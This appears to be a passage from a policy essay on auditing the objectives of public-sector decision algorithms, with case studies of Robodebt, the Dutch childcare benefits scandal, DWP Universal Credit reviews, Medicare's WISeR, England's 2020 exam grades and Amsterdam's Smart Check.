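Design B's limits cost £200,000 in overpayments that the office no longer finds. If the auditor assigns all of this to the 700 suspensions avoided, each costs

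£200,000 / 700 ≈ £286.

This figure is useful for comparing options. If a phone call before each suspension would prevent the same mistakes for £50 per mistake, Design B is an expensive way to prevent them. The figure also means that a minister who prefers Design A has to explain why £286 is too much to spend to spare an innocent household a suspension.

But the figure depends on an arbitrary choice of where to assign the cost. The office makes 5,000 reviews under both designs, so the missing 200 overpayments must come from the change in which claims it reviews. That change came from equalising the rates, not from the hearings. If the auditor assigns the cost to the 971 correct claimants with irregular earnings who no longer face a review, it is about £206 each. The auditor cannot report both figures as separate costs, because that would count the same £200,000 twice.

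A third design would separate the two limits. Design C selects the same claims as A but holds a hearing before any suspension. It still finds 1,500 overpayments. Suppose that without hearings the office would have suspended 300 overpaid claimants as well as the 700 correctly paid ones. Design C then needs 1,000 hearings at £60 each, and the 300 overpaid claimants receive an average of £50 too much while they wait. The total is £75,000, or about £107 for each wrongful suspension avoided. The original £286 was too high for this purpose, even though it left out both of these costs.

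No version of the calculation can settle how much avoiding a suspension is worth, because an average hides how much the harm varies between households. If the law guarantees a hearing before suspension, the figure matters only for the budget. The calculation also cannot determine whether equal rates justify the extra reviews or who should bear that burden, because these are questions of fairness. Design B reviews 1,171 more correct claimants with steady earnings, and 200 more correct claimants in total, and those people have done nothing wrong either.

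The resilience check tests how each design behaves when something breaks. Suppose that a fault in payroll data doubles the recorded wages of 2,000 claimants, which moves them all to the top of the ranking. Under A, they would take up 2,000 of the 5,000 reviews. A usually leads to one suspension for every five people reviewed whose claims are correct, so the office would suspend 400 people because of a single data error. Under B or C, the office would still waste many of its reviews, but each claimant could produce a payslip at a hearing before losing any money. The limit that protects due process therefore also protects resilience, which makes it better value than the cost per suspension alone indicates.

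A surge in cases could leave the office unable to hold hearings on time. If it has staff for 1,200 hearings a year and needs 1,000, a 50% rise in its caseload would leave 300 claimants waiting, and managers would be under pressure to suspend first and hold hearings later. The record of the decision could require the office to cut reviews before hearings during a surge. The auditor should also ask staff to work for a week without the model, perhaps using a random draw instead, to find out whether they still can.

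### Do official assessments question the objective?

Governments already require or recommend assessments of AI systems, and most of the questions in these assessments are about the effects of a system whose purpose someone else has chosen. A useful way to test an assessment is to check whether it would lead an official to notice that Design A ignores underpayments.

The fundamental rights impact assessment in the European Union's AI Act probably would not reveal a conflict between a system's objective and the law that the service exists to carry out. The assessment applies to public bodies that use certain high-risk systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists six elements: the processes in which the body will use the system "in line with its intended purpose", how long and how often it will do so, the people affected, the specific risks of harm to them, human oversight, and what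 will happen if the risks occur. An official could report the wrongful suspensions under risks of harm, but none of the six elements requires the body to check the intended purpose against the law.

The duty also won't apply until 2 December 2027, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed it. For high-risk systems already in use by then, the Act's duties generally apply only after a significant change in design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment also lets public bodies meet parts of the assessment by copying from, or referring to, the data protection assessment they have already made. The European digital rights network EDRi warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut that narrows the exercise to data protection. The worry is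 reasonable for objectives in particular, because an office can handle a claimant's data flawlessly without ever checking for an underpayment. Gill-Pedro, of Lund University's law faculty, is more hopeful, arguing that the assessment gives member states a "critical lever" to secure fundamental rights. The assessment could help secure them, but mainly against harms that a system causes.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department reduces it. In one part, departments give their reasons for automation, including the benefits to clients and the expected performance against targets. Departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, publish the result, and update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. An audit of an AI objective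 could use the same timetable.

The scoring is less helpful. The project section, which includes the reasons for automation, accounts for at most 22 of the 169 risk points. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score, so a project with 90 points falls from 53% to 45% of the maximum, and from "high" to "moderate" impact. When officials do not know the answer to a question, the instructions are to choose the option with the lowest score, which makes a project look safer if the question is about risk. An audit of an objective should instead treat a value of unknown status as omitted until somebody shows otherwise.

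Officials can answer a question about an AI system's purpose without discussing that purpose, as one published assessment shows. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage Employment Insurance claims includes a question about how the department will confine the system to the client needs it has identified. The answer first cites compliance with the directive and its approval process, which shows that officials followed a procedure. It then mentions random manual checks of claims where the department expects no change in benefit. These checks are much better evidence because they can reveal errors that the model would never flag.

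The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry in 2021, covers the objective most directly. Before turning to data and specific rights, officials have to explain why the agency wants an algorithm at all. They state the problem, the objective and the legal basis, and say which public values motivate the project and which could suffer. A team that answered honestly would have a good chance of noticing that underpayments were missing, but a team that had already signed a contract might copy the contractor's objective.

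De Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, propose a fuller procedure, which builds on de Fine Licht's earlier rules for conflicts between values. It has five steps:

1. Identify harms and benefits, and measure them with questionnaires about emotions, satisfaction with life and sense of purpose.
2. Weigh them by how severe they are, how avoidable, and whether they would have happened anyway.
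3. Assess the system against technical and legal criteria such as accuracy, explainability and accountability.
4. Eliminate clearly inferior options.
5. Let the people affected deliberate on any conflict between fundamental values that remains.

The second step gives harms more weight than benefits of the same size. The suggested coefficient is 1.5, which agencies can adjust. This weighting fits a common moral judgement and would strengthen the case against Design A's suspensions. It also sets another rate of exchange, here between harms and benefits, so an agency that adopts it should record who chose 1.5 and why.

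De Fine Licht and Folland apply the steps to SyRI, a Dutch framework for detecting welfare fraud by linking data from several agencies, and to the childcare benefits scandal. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that SyRI violated the right to private life. De Fine Licht and Folland conclude that the original designs were unacceptable. This is right, but the cases are not a hard test because the court and the public had already reached the same conclusion. They write that the harms were not inevitable, yet their illustrative score for inevitability is 4 out of 5, so two officials could easily read the scale in opposite directions. They reject the original designs partly because targeted audits or human screening performed at least as well, but give no figures. They acknowledge that the example does not validate the framework, and propose pilot studies and tests of whether different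 assessors agree.

Unlike a list of precautions, the framework can lead an agency to reject a system. It is less likely to reveal that an objective is incomplete. In the SyRI example, better fraud detection is listed as an expected benefit, but nobody asks whether the agencies should also have looked for people who received too little. The definitions of harm make this easy to miss. Under one definition, an event harms people if they would have been better off without it, and under another, if it directly makes them worse off. If nobody would have looked for a claimant's underpayment anyway, Design A does not make that claimant worse off, so the model does them no harm under either definition. An auditor can correct for this by comparing each claimant's payment with what they are legally owed, instead of with what they would have received without the model.

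## Cases where the aim was to save or recover money

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are over, apart from the compensation, so an auditor can only ask whether anyone could have used the documents available at the time to foresee the harm. Two programmes with similar aims are still running, and an audit could still change them. One reviews British benefit claims and the other approves medical treatment in the United States.

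### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and reduces them according to what the recipient earns in that fortnight. The tax office's records showed what employers had paid each person, usually as a total for the year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services automatically compared these totals with the income people had declared while on benefit. If the figures did not match, it asked the person to explain. When someone did not reply or could not produce payslips, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from that average.

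Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. These rules are simplified from the real ones. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, truthfully declares no income, and receives the full benefit. She then finds a job paying $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming.

| | 13 fortnights on benefit | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
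| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $500 | No claim |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | No claim |

She owes nothing, but the averaged figures show an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850.

Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, points out that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, so pay from a summer job could be treated as income earned during term.

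The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Someone who claims that another person owes money normally has to prove it, and the department had earlier used its power to get payslips from employers. Under Robodebt, it left recipients to find the evidence themselves. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so some people had to find payslips that were several years old, perhaps from a business that had since closed. When evidence was missing, the department raised a debt instead of leaving the question open.

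The objective was a sum of money from the start. The minister for social services proposed the scheme as a budget measure in 2015, and the government counted on it to save more than A$1 billion over several years. Nobody had yet established how many people had been overpaid, so an official who found that most of the mismatches were innocent would also have been reporting that the government would not save as much as it had budgeted for.

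Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some went without food, and some died by suicide. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, found that the way the scheme averaged income did not produce accurate results. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its finding that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission made 57 recommendations, and The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* lists among them a body with the power to monitor automated decisions.

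Holmes had preferred a general rise in welfare payments to a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex to set up, but the courts have since provided compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a federal judge approved a settlement of A$548.5 million on 23 June 2026, on top of an earlier A$112 million. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* adds that the government planned a law to exempt the money from tax and income tests, and that payments should arrive before the end of 2026. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, so the scheme failed even to save money.

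An auditor could have found the fault in 2015 by comparing the law, which tests income by the fortnight, with the specification of the data match, which tested it by the year. Whiteford considers averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s. A trial on a hundred old files with complete payslips would have shown how often the averages were wrong. The omitted values were correct decisions, legality, and a fair chance to answer before the department treats a debt as real. They belong to Hood's theta family (fairness and honesty).

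*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016. The government still kept it for almost three more years, so finding the fault was not the main difficulty.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance that covers much of the cost of registered childcare. The tax office pays it in advance and settles the exact amount later, so families often have to repay something even when nobody has done anything wrong.

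From 2013 the tax office used a risk model to choose which applications its officials should check. The model learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a score between 0 and 1, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials did not learn why an application had scored highly. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, although entitlement to the benefit depended on lawful residence, which many foreigners have. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax office €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

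The model had little to do with what happened to parents after selection. Parents had to pay a share of their childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax office often withdrew the whole year's allowance. For example, a parent with a €12,000 bill might receive €10,000 and have to pay €2,000, but be able to prove payment of only €1,500. A proportionate rule would count €11,500 of the costs and reduce the allowance to about €9,583, so the parent would repay €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent would have to repay the full €10,000.

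Officials then made many of these debts harder to repay by refusing an ordinary payment plan to any parent they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and reversed its position only in October 2019.

A separate team investigated childminding agencies for organised fraud and treated their customers collectively as suspects. The government wanted tougher fraud control to pay for itself, so here too officials had a financial reason to find fraud. The national ombudsman reported in 2017 on 232 parents whose allowances the tax office had stopped because they were customers of one agency, not because of individual risk scores. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government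 resigned the following month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

| Stage | Who or what decided | Harm | Would it remain without the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for an individual check | The risk model | More checks on people without Dutch nationality | Only if officials chose in the same way |
| Investigation of whole agencies | The fraud team | Allowances stopped without individual evidence | Yes |
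| Size of the debt | The law, as the tax office and courts read it | Repayment of a full year's allowance for a small gap | Yes |
| Collection | Tax officials | No ordinary payment plan for parents they labelled negligent | Yes |

These harms compounded each other, because the model made the rule fall more heavily on some people. Suppose the model raised a group's chance of a check from 2% to 4%, and everybody in the group had the €500 gap in the example. The extra 2 percentage points would cost each person about €8 on average under the proportionate rule and €200 under the all-or-nothing rule. The discrimination is equally wrong in both cases, but the law's all-or-nothing rule made it 24 times as expensive for its victims.

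An audit beforehand could have found both problems. The list of indicators would have been enough to question the use of nationality, although removing an indicator would not have guaranteed equal treatment, as Amsterdam later discovered with a welfare model it had tried hard to make fair. The recovery rule was in public court rulings, and anyone who worked through a small example could have seen that the size of the debt was unrelated to the size of the mistake. But an auditor who examined only the model would probably have missed the rule, because it was not in the model's label or code. Proportionate treatment was "omitted" from the service as a whole, whatever the model did.

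### Universal Credit reviews

In Britain, DWP is testing an AI model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November. DWP emphasises that staff will make all the decisions. The model is different from the one that scores requests for advances.

The reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, began in 2022. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes how they worked before the test. DWP picked some claims at random and others using simple rules about behaviour or circumstances that suggest a higher risk of error. An agent previewed each claim and gave the claimant two weeks to provide evidence. The agent then interviewed the claimant by telephone and closed the review, corrected the claim or referred it to the fraud team.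 DWP could suspend payments to claimants who missed the deadline. From September 2024, staff of the outsourcing company TP carried out some of the reviews, but had to hand any decision about entitlement back to DWP.

DWP has a legal duty to pay claimants on time and in full, and one stated aim of a review is to make sure they receive the right amount. However, DWP mainly measures the success of reviews by savings, which are past overpayments found plus an estimate of future overpayments prevented. Correcting an underpayment costs money and adds nothing to that figure. The National Audit Office also left underpayments out of its examination, so an outside check can have the same gap.

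The reviews had saved an estimated £581 million by March 2025, and DWP expected them to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. To close that gap, DWP would need to save about £2.6 billion a year. The 1.15 million reviews up to March 2025 saved an average of about £505 each, and at that rate DWP would need more than 5 million reviews a year. Savings per review may well rise, and some savings from earlier reviews will appear later, so this is not a forecast, but it shows why the department would want better targeting.

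The return has also been lower than DWP expected. DWP first said that the reviews had returned £7 for each pound spent, but later told MPs that this was what it had initially expected. It spent about £358 million on the reviews up to March 2025, which puts the return so far at about £1.60 per pound, though the two ratios may cover different periods. In 2024–25 only 20% of the reviewed claims were incorrect, compared with the 24% that DWP had expected and that a random sample had found. DWP reasonably replies that the random sample counts any error above 10p while the reviews look for larger ones, but four out of five reviewed claims still needed no correction.

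A good model could reduce the number of people with correct claims who are reviewed. If 20% of reviewed claims are incorrect, staff must review a million claims to find 200,000 incorrect ones, and 800,000 of those reviewed are correct. If the rate is 40%, they need to review only half a million, of which 300,000 are correct. Whether claimants are better off depends on how DWP uses the staff time this frees. While it still has a savings target to meet, it has a strong incentive to carry out more reviews.

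Some of DWP's statements about its safeguards are accurate but narrow. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer of 22 October, a minister states that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That statement is compatible with using a model to select claims for review, because a human agent decides whether to refer each claim to the fraud team. The model would still influence whose claims reach that agent. The same answer commits the department to gross savings of £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31 from all its work on fraud, error and debt, including the reviews. The minister also cites a fall in benefit fraud from a peak of 3.0% to 2.2% as evidence of strong controls. OBR, the official forecaster, is more cautious in its *Welfare trends report* (2026), which attributes the fall in fraud and error partly to new policies,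 but also to the shrinking number of claimants who joined during the pandemic, when DWP had relaxed its checks.

Other safeguards concern the claimant's welfare. Agents can call people before asking for evidence, arrange extra support, and pause a review if someone is in hospital. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes how these can fail. DWP had known since 2018 that a woman in Bristol had a history of suicidal thoughts. It reviewed her claim repeatedly from August 2024, although her doctor had told it she was a suicide risk and it is supposed to leave six months between reviews. An independent examiner upheld two complaints, about wrong advice and ignored requests to speak to the department's welfare team. DWP apologised and told her there would be no further reviews. Nothing indicates that the AI model chose her claim, and one case does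 not show how common such failures are. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had gone through a review, also raises significant questions about fair process. Its sample is small too, but it was the first empirical study of the scheme.

The earlier advances model gives a specific reason to check for unequal treatment. Besides the differences by age, the National Audit Office reports that the model sent too many requests from non-UK nationals for review. Going by its published safeguards, DWP does not use nationality in the model, unlike the Dutch tax office, but results can be unequal without it. MPs concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*.

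An auditor could question this objective before it caused harm. As early as June 2022, DWP's *TCR Update* (2022) expressed the expected outcome in its business case as a percentage of the monetary value of fraud and error. The auditor would want to know whether the new model's label counts underpayments, and whether the software enforces a longer gap between reviews or staff are only instructed to leave one. In the Bristol case, the longer gap evidently did not limit reviews. DWP could still use the answers to change the system before it expands the test.

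### Medicare and payment by savings

The American programme WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) ties its contractors' pay to saving money. Since 1 January 2026, patients in six states who have traditional Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, have needed advance approval for certain treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine. The contractors are private companies that use AI to help assess the requests. If a doctor doesn't ask for approval first, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

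Under the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a company can earn money when it refuses a request that does not meet Medicare's coverage rules. The calculation starts from the average cost of the treatment in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's quality. If the average cost were $2,000 and these steps left the company with 10%, it would earn $200 for refusing the request and nothing for approving it.

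CMS has added several limits. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company pays for each new assessment but gets at most one payment per patient for each treatment, and it loses that payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can cut the pay of companies that are slow or inaccurate.

These safeguards weaken the incentive to refuse too often but do not remove it. In the example, if one in ten wrongful refusals is later overturned, a wrongful refusal still earns the company $180 on average before any penalty. Patients with a persistent doctor are best protected. If a patient gives up or pays for the treatment themselves, the company keeps its payment.

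CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites a law under which such trials should reduce spending while preserving or enhancing the quality of care. The payment formula rewards savings directly and adjusts pay for whether companies decide accurately and on time. The programme therefore optimises savings, with human review and appeals as limits. Patients' health outcomes do not affect what companies are paid, though CMS may monitor them elsewhere.

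Early results fit the incentive. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study of the first six months, which found that spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted treatments by about 20% compared with other states, with no significant change in treatments outside the programme. Experts regard the targeted treatments as low-value in general, so much of this fall may be beneficial. But the count falls equally whether a patient avoids a useless injection or goes without one that would have helped.

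Nobody has a reliable count of the patients harmed. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Another had sent no decision letters at all. In a survey, 16 hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for treatments that patients used to get in about two. Hanson notes that the letters do not prove that anyone lost necessary care. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, finds reports of patient harm in about 1,000 pages of records. Cohen's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to obtain them, so it is not neutral, but the records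 come from the government.

An auditor could have identified the incentive in 2025, since CMS described the companies' share of the savings in its invitation to apply. The auditor could also have drawn on experience with private Medicare plans. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* mentions reports of inappropriate denials and delays when those plans required approval in advance. But the auditor could not have predicted the late letters from the payment formula. The companies blamed a rushed start, and one firm's website did not open on time. A check of Hood's lambda family (resilience) might have revealed the risk. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) records a change to the payment method on 23 December 2025, nine days before patients began to need approval.

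Comparing WISeR with alternatives might have been more useful still. Skin substitutes for wounds account for most of the spending that WISeR targets, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* attributes the growth in that spending largely to rising prices, which refusing requests does not lower. On the day WISeR began, CMS also standardised what it pays for skin substitutes across the country, and it expects this to cut spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026. The payment change will probably save far more on skin substitutes than the companies' refusals, without making patients wait.

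WISeR is still running in early December 2026. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme going expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. Unless Congress or CMS intervenes, the trial will continue until the end of 2031, and CMS may extend it to more states and treatments.

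### Would a lawyer have been enough?

A sceptic could object that Robodebt, the most famous of these cases, gives no reason to use a public value audit. Its central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand, so it barely counts as AI. It was also unlawful, and a competent lawyer could have stopped it quickly by checking it against the Social Security Act, without a table of administrative values.

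Much of this is right. A lawyer is better qualified than a values auditor to decide whether a debt is legal, and an audit of Robodebt would mostly have repeated what the lawyer found. Robodebt was also too simple to be strong evidence about machine learning. Its designers wrote the faulty rule down, so an auditor could have read it directly. To find a similar fault in a learned model, an auditor needs to know the label it was trained to predict and often needs the data as well.

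Correct legal advice was available but was not enough to stop Robodebt. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that income averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal ministers considered in 2015 did not include this warning. Later, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases. As Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out, neither these decisions nor several inquiries by oversight agencies ended the scheme.

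This reply also counts against audits, because officials who could suppress a legal opinion could have suppressed an audit too. Whichever values the auditor used, an audit would have had a better chance only if the department had to publish it before launch or someone outside the department could stop the scheme until the gap was closed.

The Dutch case answers the objection better. A lawyer who asked before October 2019 whether the tax office could recover a full year's allowance would have found that the highest administrative court allowed it, yet the resulting debts were absurd. An auditor whose list included equity or proportionality would have had a reason to object that the lawyer lacked. There is also no obvious legal rule against judging British benefit reviews by the money they save. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, did find a legal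 fault with WISeR, but it was procedural. CMS should have submitted the document launching the programme to Congress before it took effect. Correcting that would not have changed the companies' pay.

An auditor who objects to lawful schemes will sometimes be wrong. Many programmes are measured by money saved, without counting underpayments or waiting time, and most of them never become scandals. These four cases can't show how many false alarms an audit would raise, because two of them are famous for having gone wrong. The gap an auditor could find in the British reviews today is similar in kind to the one in Australia in 2015, but the safeguards are much stronger. British agents interview claimants and look at evidence before they correct a claim, a step that Robodebt left out.

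## Cases where fairness or consistency was built in

An auditor using almost any list of values would have questioned Robodebt, because its designers were trying to recover money and had left fairness out. The benefit of an audit is less obvious when designers have already thought about fairness. The designers in the three cases below, from England, Amsterdam and Peru, had done so, but each system still treated some people badly.

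### England's exam grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Students still needed grades, especially for A levels, the exams they usually take at 18 and that universities use to decide whom to admit. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to give the grade each student would probably have achieved in each subject, and to rank the students. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how Ofqual used this information.

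The grades teachers predicted were generous. They would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would perform on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so students with strict teachers would have lost out. Research suggested that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades, so for most classes Ofqual used the teachers' rankings and ignored their predicted grades.

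The model first worked out how many students at each school should get each grade in a subject. The predicted share of students at a given grade or better was

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

where *c* is the share of the school's students who had reached that grade in recent years. The model used students' earlier exam results and the national pattern to predict a share for this year's students, *q*, and for the school's previous students, *p*. The last term, *r*, is the proportion of students whose earlier results Ofqual could find. The formula therefore starts with the school's record and adjusts it if this year's students seem stronger or weaker than their predecessors.

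In Ofqual's example, a class has 35 students, and 42.7% of the school's previous students got a B or better. The predicted share at B or better is

42.7% + 0.89 × (43.7% − 38.3%) ≈ 47.5%

or 17 students, and the teachers' ranking determines which 17. The same calculation puts 34 students at E, the lowest pass, or better. The student ranked 35th therefore fails, even if the teacher predicted a C. Ofqual later adjusted the national totals, which could move students who were close to a boundary, but this did not involve looking at anyone's work.

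The formula could also limit the best students' grades. Suppose nobody at a school had recently achieved an A* in physics, and this year's class had the same earlier results as previous classes. Then *c* is zero, *q* equals *p*, and the model predicts no A* grades, however good the top student is. Ofqual considered adjusting for improving schools but decided against it because few schools improve steadily. Only 0.8% of schools had results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, that rose by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016.

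Small classes were an exception, since a few past students say little about the next ones. Ofqual measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the past entry. For a class of 8 at a school with 24 past students, this is

1 / (0.5/8 + 0.5/24) = 12.

For classes of fewer than 15 students, Ofqual's model gave some weight to teachers' grades, and for the smallest classes it used only those grades. This was statistically sensible, but it meant that students in small classes benefited from their teachers' generous grading. Fee-paying schools tend to have smaller A-level classes, so their students were more likely to gain. Ofqual could have kept national results steady by marking down larger classes. It refused because students in those classes would then have been worse off in absolute terms, as well as relative to students in small classes.

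Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The share of grades at A or above had risen by 2.4 percentage points, but about 39% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's prediction, but a one-grade difference could still lose a student a place to study medicine. Ofqual's tests of the model on 2019 data had the same weakness. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade, and this result assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly.

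After widespread protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades on 17 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) covers students' final grades, which were the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade.

Both sides appealed to fairness. The education secretary directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades as similar as possible to that of previous years. This protects students in other years, who compete with the 2020 students for places and jobs. Ofqual's own first aim was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved. It acknowledged that grades that were too low would do far more harm than grades that were too high, and it considered being more generous for this reason, but it gave priority to steady standards, with some leniency in the details. In audit terms, a limit protected steady national results, while a student's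 claim to a grade based on their own work was omitted, except as far as the teacher's ranking reflected it. An auditor who recorded only that the model "satisfies theta" would have missed this conflict between two kinds of fairness.

Ofqual also checked whether the process had introduced bias between demographic or socio-economic groups and found no evidence that it had. That may well be right, but it does not justify failing a student because somebody had to be ranked 35th. Ofqual could have required a person to examine the student's work before changing a grade by two or more, which happened to under 4% of grades. This would have prevented some of the worst errors but would not have helped the much larger number of students who dropped one grade.

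The reversal helped individual students at the expense of other year groups. Someone who had earned a B in 2019 and applied to university a year later now competed with students whose teachers had predicted their grades on the assumption that they would do well on exam day. The reversal also disadvantaged students with strict teachers, which was one of the problems the model was supposed to solve.

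### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to choose which new applications for welfare benefits its staff should investigate. After the childcare benefits scandal, the city wanted to show that it could do this fairly. According to the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, the aim was to protect vulnerable people rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. In internal documents, the city specified that the model should lead to fewer investigations but a higher share of rejections among the people investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and outperform caseworkers.

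Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and documents and designed further tests, which the city ran on its own data. The city had chosen a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and gave it 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which was gender, ethnic background or another characteristic that discrimination law protects. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The model learned from past investigations, which were labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

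There are several ways to measure whether such a model is fair. The first version had these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

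The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the second measure and against non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city chose the third to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. But the third measure is the product of the first two (for Dutch applicants, 34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7%). If the model still flags one group more often than the other, equalising the share of people wrongly flagged makes flags less reliable for one group than for the other.

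A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between groups at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. But no model can close all four gaps if it wrongly flags some people and the groups differ in how often an investigation is justified.

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had a different bias, wrongly investigating women more often than men but non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

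The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had needed no investigation, it gave more weight to non-Western applicants and less to Western ones. It did the reverse for applications that had needed one. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. However, the city had corrected only the bias by nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and this difference grew.

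The Participation Council, through which benefit recipients and their advocates advise the city, objected to the project itself. An outside adviser also saw "unfixable problems" in using the algorithm on real people, according to an account published by the Pulitzer Center. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought it could make the benefits system more efficient and less biased. A better fairness statistic cannot settle this disagreement, because someone who thinks a city should not use a model to decide whom to suspect will still think so if the model treats everyone equally. According to an overview published by openresearch.amsterdam, citizens played a crucial role in developing the model, but the pilot went ahead despite the objections, so that role did not include a veto.

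From June to August 2023 the model checked all new applications, this time with real consequences. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city carried out more investigations than before, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the model, and the city council agreed the following April.

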